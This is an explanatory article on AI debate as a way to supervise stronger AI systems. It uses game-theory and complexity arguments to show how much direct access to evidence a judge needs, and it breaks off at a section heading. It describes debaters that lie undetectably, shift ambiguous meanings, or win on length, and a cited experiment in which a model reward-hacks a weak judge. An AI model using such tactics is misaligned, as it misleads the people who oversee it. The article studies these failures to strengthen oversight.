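# How much direct access to evidence a judge needs for AI debate to work

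## What a judge can check in a debate, and who chooses the check

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisor. Two AI systems, the *debaters*, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker *judge*, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since studied it with proofs and experiments.

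In most versions of AI debate, the judge checks a few facts directly and relies for the rest on two systems that each gain by winning. A judge who could read and understand all the evidence would hardly need the debaters, while one who could see none of it would have only their word to go on. How far anyone can trust the verdict therefore depends on how many facts the judge checks and, less obviously, on who chooses them.

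### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

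Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at any earlier statement could have reached the wrong answer. The debate follows a single line of attack and reply and leaves out nearly everything else one might say about Alaska and Bali, so it stays short even when the full set of arguments is enormous.

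All of this rests on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a debater does best by being honest, because a capable opponent will catch dishonesty. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

Developers can use the verdict as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a model wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a smaller model voted eight times on whether the solution was right. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the copy that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. After training, a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

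Debates often rely on a weak judge because no better one is available. Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may naturally use an older model to judge the training of its successor. Human judges can also be too weak. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to detect this from the finished paper.

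A weak judge working alone is also easy to exploit. When the solution-writer in the mathematics experiment trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge kept this ability for much longer. Peak accuracy was modestly higher, at about 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

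To measure what the opponent contributes to a debate, experimenters need a version without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* for this purpose. A single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The expert is assigned an answer at random, so half the time it defends the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly.

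That even split makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that debate may do better partly because the consultant is wrong so often, and adds *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks the answer it will defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes a sharper comparison with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side. Neither speaker replies to the other, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from refutation.

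The latest study with human judges shows how much debate can be expected to help when the judge has only arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, choosing the participants' starting beliefs so that roughly half began on the wrong side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. So the opponent helped, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 slipped from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

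### Three costs of judging

A judge in a debate can spend effort reading what the debaters wrote, checking the underlying facts, or making a judgement on a particular step. A contract shows how different these can be. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses legal drafting as its motivating case, because a misplaced comma can cost millions but nobody can afford to have experts read an entire contract for every training example.

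Suppose a supplier and a buyer have signed a contract of 500 pages, or about 250,000 words. Alice and Bob are debating whether the supplier may raise its prices without the buyer's consent. Alice argues that it may not, citing clause 14.2 on page 212, which requires consent for any increase. Bob argues that it may. He is right, because Schedule 9 on page 461 overrides clause 14.2 and lets the supplier make "reasonable adjustments" to its charges once a year. At 250 words a minute, a judge would need almost 17 hours to read the whole contract.

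Reading the *transcript* could take under three minutes if each debater makes three 100-word statements, the format Carro and colleagues used. It could also take longer than reading the contract, because in some protocols one debater writes out every step of its reasoning. Here that might mean an entry for each of some 12,000 sentences, of which the judge looks at only a few. An AI judge may also favour long answers. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no word limit wrote more and more and won almost every time for this reason.

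Checking a *raw fact* means looking at a piece of the evidence itself rather than a debater's statement about it. Here, the judge would turn to page 461 and read what is there, which takes a minute or two. A debate's *access budget* is the number of raw facts the judge may see or check this way.

The wording on page 461 may not settle whether an 8% increase is a "reasonable adjustment", however. That question requires a *human judgement* on a single step, which might take a lawyer an afternoon. A debate could need one such ruling or forty, regardless of how long the transcript is or how many pages the judge opens.

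Theorists differ in which of these they count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count requests for human judgement separately from the judge's other work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the total number of bits the judge reads from the transcript and the evidence, excluding any parts of the transcript the judge skips. A protocol can have a small count under one method and a large count under the other, so comparing their results requires care.

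### Four ways a fact reaches the judge

If the judge of the contract dispute can read only one page, how much that page helps depends on how it is chosen.

In an *opponent-directed check*, the judge looks at the place where one debater says the other is wrong. Alice commits to the claim that no provision in the contract allows an increase without consent. Bob replies that page 461 contains one. The judge opens page 461 and sees that Alice's claim is false. If Bob had been bluffing, the judge would have seen that from the same page. Irving and colleagues described a protocol of this kind in 2018, in which the debaters keep halving the area of dispute until one small item is left to check. The check relies on Bob to do all the searching, so if he cannot find the page, the judge's one look is of little use.

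With a *judge-chosen check*, the judge decides which claim to test. Alice's statement about clause 14.2 is specific and sounds central, so the judge turns to page 212 and finds that Alice quoted it accurately. Although the check is done correctly, it makes the wrong verdict more likely. Picking the right claim takes some understanding of the dispute, which a weak judge may not have. Judges in the 2026 experiment *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* chose what to check in this way, asking a separate model that had the source text up to 20 questions about the debaters' assertions.

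A *random check* selects pages by chance. Its main advantage is that neither debater can influence the selection, but it will usually miss a single exception. One page drawn from 500 has a 1-in-500 chance of being page 461, and even a draw of 50 pages would include it only one time in ten. Random checks work much better when the problem is widespread. If a tenth of the pages contradicted Alice, seven random pages would be more likely than not to include one of them.

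The last route is *debater-shown evidence*, in which a debater selects a genuine piece of the evidence and shows it to the judge. In the reading-comprehension debates of Michael and colleagues, debaters could quote word for word from a story that the judge had not read, and the software marked these quotations as authentic. Quotations were limited to 250 characters a turn, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, debaters showed the judge single pixels of an image. This route depends on the evidence being impossible to fake. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden.

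A debater can still quote authentic evidence selectively. If Alice chooses the page, the judge sees clause 14.2 but learns nothing about Schedule 9. If Bob chooses, the judge sees page 461. With a budget of two pages, the judge could see both, but would then have to work out which one governs. A debater chooses what the judge sees both here and in an opponent-directed check. But the judge has to weigh debater-shown evidence, whereas an opponent-directed check tests a point on which the debaters directly contradict each other, and the rules fix in advance what each possible finding means for the verdict.

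### Some vocabulary from complexity theory

The proofs about debate use terms from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time, memory or other resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. The judge is the *verifier* and the debaters are the *provers*.

The size of an input, usually written *n*, is the number of bits it contains. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², up to a constant factor. For an input of 100 bits, *n*² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

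*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it could find that evidence itself. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy. It is still unknown whether P and NP are different.

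*PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) explain in *Complexity Theory* that the player can do so if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win. A debate has the same alternating structure, so Irving and colleagues matched a judge working alone to P, a judge with one AI presenting evidence to NP, and a judge watching a debate of polynomially many turns to PSPACE. They offered this as an analogy because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

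An *oracle* is a source that answers each question, or *query*, correctly in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. In debate theory the oracle usually stands for human judgement, though it can also be a database, a search engine or a sensor. The lawyer who rules on "reasonable adjustments" would be an oracle, and the ruling would answer one query.

A debate protocol should provide two guarantees, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that when a claim is true, an honest debater can successfully defend it with at least a stated probability, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when a claim is false and one debater opposes it honestly, the judge accepts it with at most a smaller stated probability, however cleverly the other debater argues. Neither probability has to be close to perfect at first. If each run of a protocol gives the right verdict 90% of the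 time, a majority vote over three independent runs is right 97.2% of the time, and more runs improve on that.

*Logarithmic* growth is very slow. The base-2 logarithm of a number is roughly how many times you can halve it before reaching 1, which is also about how many binary digits you need to pick out one item among that many. Nine digits are enough to pick out one page of the 500-page contract, and 18 are enough to pick out one word. Doubling the contract's length adds one digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. If a judge had to read exactly as many bits as the logarithm of the number of words, the judge would read 18 bits for this contract and 38 for a million contracts of the same length.

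## Why a judge with no access to the facts has no guarantee

Alice and Bob each look at a flipped coin under a cup. Alice argues that it shows heads, and Bob argues that it shows tails. The judge can't look at the coin and has to pick a winner from what they say.

A short argument from game theory explains why nobody can usefully debate a hidden coin, though Irving and colleagues don't spell it out. The argument covers much more than coins. A judge with no access to the facts can do better than it predicts only where one of its assumptions fails.

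### The same game whichever way the coin fell

Suppose the coin is fair, so the judge starts out at 50-50, and assume the following:

- The verdict depends only on what the debaters say. The judge may follow any rule for turning words into a verdict, including a partly random one.
- Each debater can make the same statements whichever way the coin fell.
- Each debater cares only about winning, so a lie costs nothing in itself.
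- Both debaters play as well as possible.

Alice and Bob play the same game whether the coin shows heads or tails. In both cases, they can choose from the same statements, the judge reacts to each exchange in the same way, and winning is worth the same.

With a limit on the number and length of statements, a zero-sum game like this has a *value*. This is a probability of winning that Alice can secure however well Bob plays, and that Bob can keep her from exceeding. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. Call it *v*. When the coin shows heads, Alice is right, so the judge is correct with probability *v*. When it shows tails, Bob is right and the judge is correct with probability 1 − *v*. The judge's overall accuracy is

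½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½.

This holds even if the debaters are unevenly matched. Alice might win 80% of the time because she speaks last. The judge would then be right in 80% of the cases where the coin shows heads and 20% of the cases where it shows tails, which still averages 50% for a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and Alice wins a fraction *v* of debates, the judge's accuracy is 0.7*v* + 0.3(1 − *v*). That can't exceed 70%, which the judge could get by answering "heads" every time without listening to the debate.

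Honesty gives Alice no advantage here. She can describe what she saw, but Bob can give, word for word, the description he would have given if the coin had shown tails, and the judge can't tell which of them is making it up, however long the questioning lasts. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) contains a related proof about a player who sends free messages to another in the hope of cooperation. Trustworthy and untrustworthy senders both want the other player to cooperate, so both have reason to send whatever message works best. The messages therefore carry no information, and any finite number of extra rounds leaves the listener no better informed.

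### Two contracts, one transcript

Someone lying about a 500-page contract might never make a mistake that exposes the lie, even though the contract contains thousands of facts and a coin toss is only one. A proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in *Debate is efficient with your time* gives a reason to think so.

In the contract dispute, Bob was right that the supplier may raise its prices, because Schedule 9 on page 461 permits "reasonable adjustments". Alice would be right under a second contract that is identical except for one extra word on page 461, so that the supplier may *not* make such adjustments.

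In one possible debate, Alice opens and argues throughout as an honest Alice would if the second contract were the real one, while Bob answers her each time as an honest Bob would if the first were real. The resulting transcript could occur with either contract. If the first is real, Bob is honest and Alice is lying, and if the second is real, the reverse is true. A judge who doesn't open page 461 sees the same transcript in both cases, so the judge gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them.

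Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for inputs made of bits. Their proof covers any yes-or-no question whose answer depends on every bit, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping that bit alone flips the answer. For each bit, they build a transcript that fits both such an input and the same input with that bit flipped. The hidden coin is the case where the input has only one bit.

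This argument is in some ways more worrying than the one about the coin. The judge could read the other 499 pages carefully and still be wrong. To lie, Alice only has to describe a contract that differs from the real one by a word, so nearly everything she says about it will be true. She doesn't have to invent a whole false contract and keep it consistent.

A judge who opens page 461 with probability *p* after hearing this transcript does better, but only by a limited amount. The rest of the time, the judge behaves identically with both contracts, so the chances of error with the two contracts add up to at least 1 − *p*. To keep both at one third or less, the judge must open that page at least a third of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to all the bits together and show that the number of bits a judge must read grows at least logarithmically with the size of the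 input.

These are worst cases. Many real contracts repeat their important terms, so a judge who misses one mention may find another. But a guarantee also has to cover a contract where the answer depends on page 461 alone, and a debater who wants to mislead the judge will look for such cases.

### When words alone can be enough

Some disputes don't depend on any hidden fact. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is a prime number and Bob replies that it equals 89 × 97. The judge can multiply the two numbers and see that Bob is right, whatever Alice says next. The judge needed help finding the factors but didn't need any facts beyond those in the question.

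The PSPACE result that Irving and colleagues proved is of this kind. Their judge is a procedure that takes the question and the debaters' statements as input, and the question fully determines the right answer. They also use the board game Go as an example. A novice can't tell whether a position is winning, but can watch two excellent players play it out and then count the score. The novice sees the whole board and knows the rules, so lacks only skill. The coin argument doesn't apply, because the verdict depends on the position as well as on what the players do.

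Practical questions usually mix reasoning with facts about the world, so the judge's own knowledge matters a lot. In the vacation debate, Bob ended by saying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Suppose Alice answers that this year it takes eight. A judge who renewed a passport last month can tell who is right, but one who has never owned a passport is no better off than with the hidden coin. The first judge has access to the relevant fact because they learned it before the debate.

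This kind of access is easy to overlook and hard to measure. The judge's beliefs can also be out of date, and a debater may do well by appealing to a false one. Still, this access may partly explain why debates helped the non-experts studied by Carro and colleagues, who were given only the arguments.

A judge can also learn to spot bad liars, for example if Alice becomes vague whenever she has to defend a false claim. But training rewards whatever wins, so if vagueness loses debates, training will tend to remove it. Irving and colleagues' central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, seems most plausible where a lie has to fit with many things the judge can test. With the coin, all Bob can say in reply to a lie is "no, it shows tails", and he could say that just as easily if it were false. On questions like this, the judge's accuracy would probably drift down towards 50% as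 the debaters get better.

Finally, debaters may be penalized for lying. Suppose a debater earns 100 points for winning and loses 60 for making a false statement. The judge accepts whatever the debaters agree on and guesses at random when they disagree. If the coin shows heads and Bob says "tails", he wins half the time, which earns him 50 points on average, less than the 60 he loses for lying. He does better to concede, and the judge learns the truth without lifting the cup. If the penalty is only 40 points, Bob lies, Alice does the same when the coin shows tails, and the judge is back to guessing.

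*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses a more realistic version of this. Two advisers with opposing biases know how good a proposal is, and a decision-maker has to accept or reject it. The advisers can misreport its quality, but lying has a downside for them that grows with the size of the lie. In every *equilibrium*, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, the decision-maker listens to at least one adviser. If the decision-maker ignored both, they would have no reason to lie, and their honest reports would then be worth listening to. But every equilibrium also involves some lying. In the equilibria Vaccari considers plausible, the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time, and most reliably when the proposal is very good or very bad.

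Adding an opponent doesn't always help in such models. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares one biased source with two opposed ones. The second source makes it harder for the first to mislead, but adds its own distortions. It helps the decision-maker when lying would hurt that source enough. A very sceptical decision-maker can learn almost everything from a single source and may be worse off with two. Vaccari found something similar for courts, where an inquiry led by the judge can be better than a trial between two opposing sides if the evidence isn't fully verifiable. Earlier work by Hyun Song Shin found that the trial is always at least as informative as the inquiry when the evidence is fully verifiable.

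Vaccari mentions the effort of misrepresenting the facts and the expected loss of reputation as deterrents to lying. A debater can lose its reputation only if somebody eventually finds out the truth, so the second deterrent depends on someone having access to the facts later. The basic debate game rewards debaters only for the verdict, so nothing deters lying unless the developers add a penalty.

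### Advice from interested parties

Economists have studied biased advisers for more than forty years. Most of their models fall into two groups, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In *cheap talk* models, advisers can say anything without penalty, while in *verifiable disclosure* models, they can keep quiet but can't lie.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known cheap-talk model, in which a single adviser can credibly convey only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a builder knows what a repair will cost, while the client knows only that every amount from $0 to $100,000 is equally likely. The client wants to budget exactly what the repair will cost, and the builder wants the budget to be $10,000 higher. For each of them, the harm from a wrong budget grows with the square of its distance from the amount they want.

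If the client believed the builder's figures, the builder would add $10,000 to each of them. He can credibly say only whether the cost is above or below $30,000. The client then budgets $65,000 if he says "above" and $15,000 if he says "below". A builder whose repair costs exactly $30,000 would like $40,000, which is halfway between those budgets, so he has no preference between the two messages. If the repair costs less, he prefers to say "below", because $65,000 is further than $15,000 from the budget he wants.

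The builder can convey some of the truth because he and the client partly want the same thing. The more their interests differ, the less he can convey, and if he wanted $25,000 or more above the true cost, nothing he said would be informative. A debater who only wants to win has no such shared interest with the judge. In the coin dispute, Alice always wants the judge to be more confident in heads.

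A second adviser can help a great deal, depending on how the two advisers' interests are related. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that two advisers can usually reveal everything, however biased they are, when the decision has more than one dimension. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the idea with a government budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military, and neither is biased about healthcare.

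The policymaker can set the education budget based only on the right-wing analyst's report and the military budget based only on the left-wing analyst's report, with the rest going to healthcare. The left-wing analyst can then affect only the split between the military and healthcare. She agrees with the policymaker about that split, so she has no reason to lie. The same is true of the right-wing analyst. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version in the laboratory and found that two senders conveyed more information than one.

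This works because each adviser agrees with the policymaker about something that matters to the decision. In his earlier draft, Battaglini (1999) points out that the method fails when the advisers' biases lie along a single line, as they do when the two want exactly opposite things. Ambrus and Takahashi found that it can also fail because spending can't be negative. The two reports might together imply spending more than the whole budget, and the policymaker then needs a response that leaves neither adviser better off for having lied. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no such response exists, and the policymaker no longer learns the full truth.

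A debate over a single verdict is an especially bad case. Anything that makes Alice more likely to win makes Bob less likely to, so the judge can't trust either of them, even on a side issue. There are also only two possible verdicts. Vaccari shows that when two opposed advisers can lie without penalty and the decision-maker has only two options, no equilibrium gives the decision-maker enough information to choose correctly every time. When the advisers contradict each other, a decision-maker with more options might choose something both dislike, which would discourage them from lying. A judge who has to name a winner can't do that. Vaccari's advisers at least agree when a proposal is extremely good or bad, whereas debaters in a zero-sum game never agree on who should win.

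Opposed interests become useful once the advisers can prove what they say. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers with verifiable information. In the coin example, suppose either debater may lift the cup. Alice will lift it if the coin shows heads, and Bob will if it shows tails. One of them always gains by revealing the truth, so the judge can learn it by looking at the coin.

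One debater could be enough if the judge is shrewd. Suppose only Alice is present and she doesn't lift the cup. A judge who knows that she could have lifted it, and that she wants the verdict to be heads, will conclude that the coin shows tails. A more trusting judge might believe her when she says "heads". Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it isn't generally sufficient when the decision-maker is neither. But the decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is promising for debate because the judge is weak by design.

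The result requires the debater with the true answer to have a proof that the judge can recognise, and some claims are much easier to prove than others. Bob can prove that the contract allows a price increase by showing the judge page 461. If Alice were right that no provision allows one, she would have to show the judge all 500 pages to prove it.

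## One check is enough when an opponent can point to the error

With Bob opposing her, Alice doesn't have to show the judge all 500 pages. She can assert that no provision allows a price increase, and the judge reads only the page that Bob says proves her wrong.

Some false claims don't contain an obvious error for Bob to point to. If Alice says there are 19 prime numbers up to 64 when there are 18, her mistake is in a total that depends on all 64 numbers. A few rounds of argument can still reduce the dispute to one number that the judge can check.

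### Halving the dispute

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes are in a range of numbers. Alice splits her total into one count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice splits that count the same way, and they continue until the disputed range contains a single number.

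Suppose Alice gets to 19 by treating 57 as prime:

| Round | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32: 11 | 33–64: 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48: 4 | 49–64: 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–56: 1 | 57–64: 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–60: 2 | 61–64: 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 5 | 57–58: 1 | 59–60: 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57: 1 | 58: 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

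The judge tests 57, finds that it equals 3 × 19, and rules for Bob. Over six rounds, the judge has done six additions and one primality test. Each doubling of the range adds one round but no more tests. Counting the primes up to about a billion takes 30 rounds, and counting them up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, takes 100.

In every round, Alice's two counts have to add up to the count she is defending, so if that count is wrong, at least one of the two is wrong as well. If her original total was right, she can answer truthfully throughout, and the final test will confirm her answer whichever counts Bob challenges.

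It matters that Bob chooses the half. If the judge tossed a coin each round instead, the debate would reach 57 only one time in 64. With 30 rounds, the chance of reaching a single error would be about one in a billion.

For the final check, the judge can also look at hidden evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many of the contract's 500 pages mention the supplier's charges. In at most nine rounds, they can narrow their disagreement to one page, so an access budget of one is enough.

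Irving and colleagues apply the same method to long simulations. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about only one step, which the judge computes directly. This works only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting point always leads to the same result.

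### What perfect debaters can settle

Irving and colleagues also proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer from a debate with polynomially many turns, provided that both debaters play perfectly.

The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in some game. Alice moves first, Bob replies, and the judge checks a simple condition at the end to decide who won. Alice can force a win if the answer to the problem is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

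Debates of this kind can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by going through every possible debate one at a time and reusing the same memory. This would take exponentially long but wouldn't need much space.

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and they might need a great deal of it to count primes. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps to count the primes with up to *n* bits, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200-bit numbers. The judge would need only 200 rounds and one test, but no real Alice could compute the correct total. If she made up a plausible one, no real Bob could tell which half was wrong.

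### Committing to every step

Halving also requires Alice to describe each stage of her argument precisely, in few enough words for the judge to read. In 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters often got away with ambiguous descriptions. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that also uses primes.

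Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She might argue that there are three up to 5, which is true, and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if it includes 5, which she has already counted. If Bob attacks the second count, she can say she meant to include 5, and if he says she has counted 5 twice, she can say she meant to leave it out.

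*Cross-examination* prevents this. Bob questions a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the later part of the debate and asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If several copies give the same answer, Bob attacks whichever part that answer makes false. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. This is awkward to do with people, but developers can rerun an AI debater without the later messages.

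Alice then has to settle on a whole argument before she knows where Bob will attack it, even if the argument is far too long for the judge to read. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in exponential time, though the evidence may be exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use a simpler protocol. Alice writes out her full computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice wins if the step is correct; otherwise, Bob wins.

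In the prime-counting dispute, Alice's record could be a running total with 64 entries. The correct total is 16 at both 56 and 57, but Alice makes her first error at 57, where she writes 17. All her later totals are one too high, although each follows correctly from the one before. Bob names the entry for 57, and the judge reads Alice's totals for 56 and 57 and tests whether 57 is prime.

Bob has to pick the right entry. If he named the one for 60, the judge would see that the total stayed at 18, confirm that 60 isn't prime, and rule for Alice, even though the correct total there is 17. The judge doesn't need to know whether the earlier entries are true. If the final answer is wrong, some entry must be the first wrong one, and it doesn't follow from the entries before it.

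### Debaters with limited time

A guarantee is more useful if an honest debater can afford to play the winning strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined *doubly-efficient debate*, in which neither the honest debater nor the judge needs too much computing time. They describe a protocol with three quantities:

- the time an honest debater needs
- the time the judge needs
- the number of queries the judge makes to the oracle

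The goal is for the debater's time to be polynomial in the size of the problem, the judge's time to be much smaller, and the number of queries to stay fixed or at least grow slowly.

The protocol must also be complete and sound, meaning that an honest debater on either side wins more than half the time. The time limit applies only to the honest debater, so this guarantee must hold even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins every time in the paper's protocols.

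The oracle here is a person's judgement on a single step. During training, the debaters, Alice and Bob, predict what the person would say, while the judge asks the person, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

The table gives three of the theorems. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. The notation O(...) leaves out constant factors, so O(1) means a number that doesn't grow with *T*.

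| Theorem | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | The debaters keep halving the computation | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3 | Alice writes out every step and Bob names one | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 7.1 | Alice also proposes the solution, then writes out every step of checking it | O(*T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |

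In all three, the judge needs at most one query. The halving protocol takes about 20 rounds for a million steps and about 40 for a trillion, and the judge reads a snapshot of the computer's memory in each round. Bob can keep up because he reruns only the part still in dispute. He reruns the whole computation in the first round, half of it in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, for a total of about 2*T* steps.

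If the snapshots are too large to read, the debaters can use the protocol in which Alice writes out every step. The judge then reads only the disputed step and the earlier entries it depends on.

Theorem 7.1 covers problems where finding a solution is harder than checking it. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a literature review on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice produces a plan, justifies each part and carries it out. One step might be to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, which requires human judgement. If she finds 400 studies, checking that step in full would take 400 judgements. In a debate, Bob names one study that he says Alice should have left out, and a person assesses only that study.

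A judge who makes one query reads more than one bit, because they must also read which step Bob disputes. Naming one step in a million takes 20 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts every bit the judge reads, so its count grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the debate without human feedback after training. The user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

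### Why one AI can't do this for every oracle

Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE, where *IP* stands for interactive proof, shows that a single AI can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem without an opponent. The result no longer holds when the computation consults an oracle, so an opponent may still be needed there.

The proof turns logical statements into algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "x and y" becomes the product xy. The formula also accepts numbers with no logical meaning, such as x = 5 and y = 3, which give 15. These extra values are useful because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. If both have degree 10 in one variable, they agree at no more than 10 values, so a judge who picks one of a million values at random will tell them apart at least 99.999% of the time. A lie about one case among trillions produces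 a polynomial that differs from the true one at almost every value, so the judge can catch it with a random check and doesn't need Bob to point to it.

We have no formula for human judgement. A lawyer can say whether a price increase is valid if the buyer has consented (1) or hasn't (0), but not if the consent is 5. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chor, Goldreich and Hastad, 1990) showed that this limit is not specific to Shamir's proof, by proving that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. The PCP theorem, which lets a judge test a specially encoded proof by reading three random bits, also fails when there is an oracle.

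In complexity theory, a result *relativizes* if it stays true when everyone involved has access to the same oracle. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), describes how IP = PSPACE surprised the field and led many people to reconsider how important relativization was. Relativization matters a great deal for human oversight because the judge can ask people questions but can't inspect the rules behind their answers.

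*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that, without an opponent, a judge checking some *t*-step computations that use an oracle with random answers must make a number of queries proportional to *t*. Letting the AI and the judge talk for longer doesn't help, and neither does assuming that a dishonest AI has limited computing power.

The proof uses the fact that it is hard to tell apart two oracles that differ in one random place. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the outcome depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every one. A judge who checked only a random sample of the answers would usually miss a single lie.

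An honest Bob can compare Alice's record with the answers he expects from the oracle and point to where they differ. The judge then asks the oracle that one question. This works for any oracle because nobody needs a formula for it. Similarly, the PSPACE theorem for debate still holds because the judge can query the oracle when checking the final condition.

One AI can be enough if the computation can tolerate some wrong answers or the oracle signs its answers cryptographically. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) point out in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that debate avoids the limit on single-AI protocols by making a strong assumption of its own, that one debater is honest.

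### What the single check relies on

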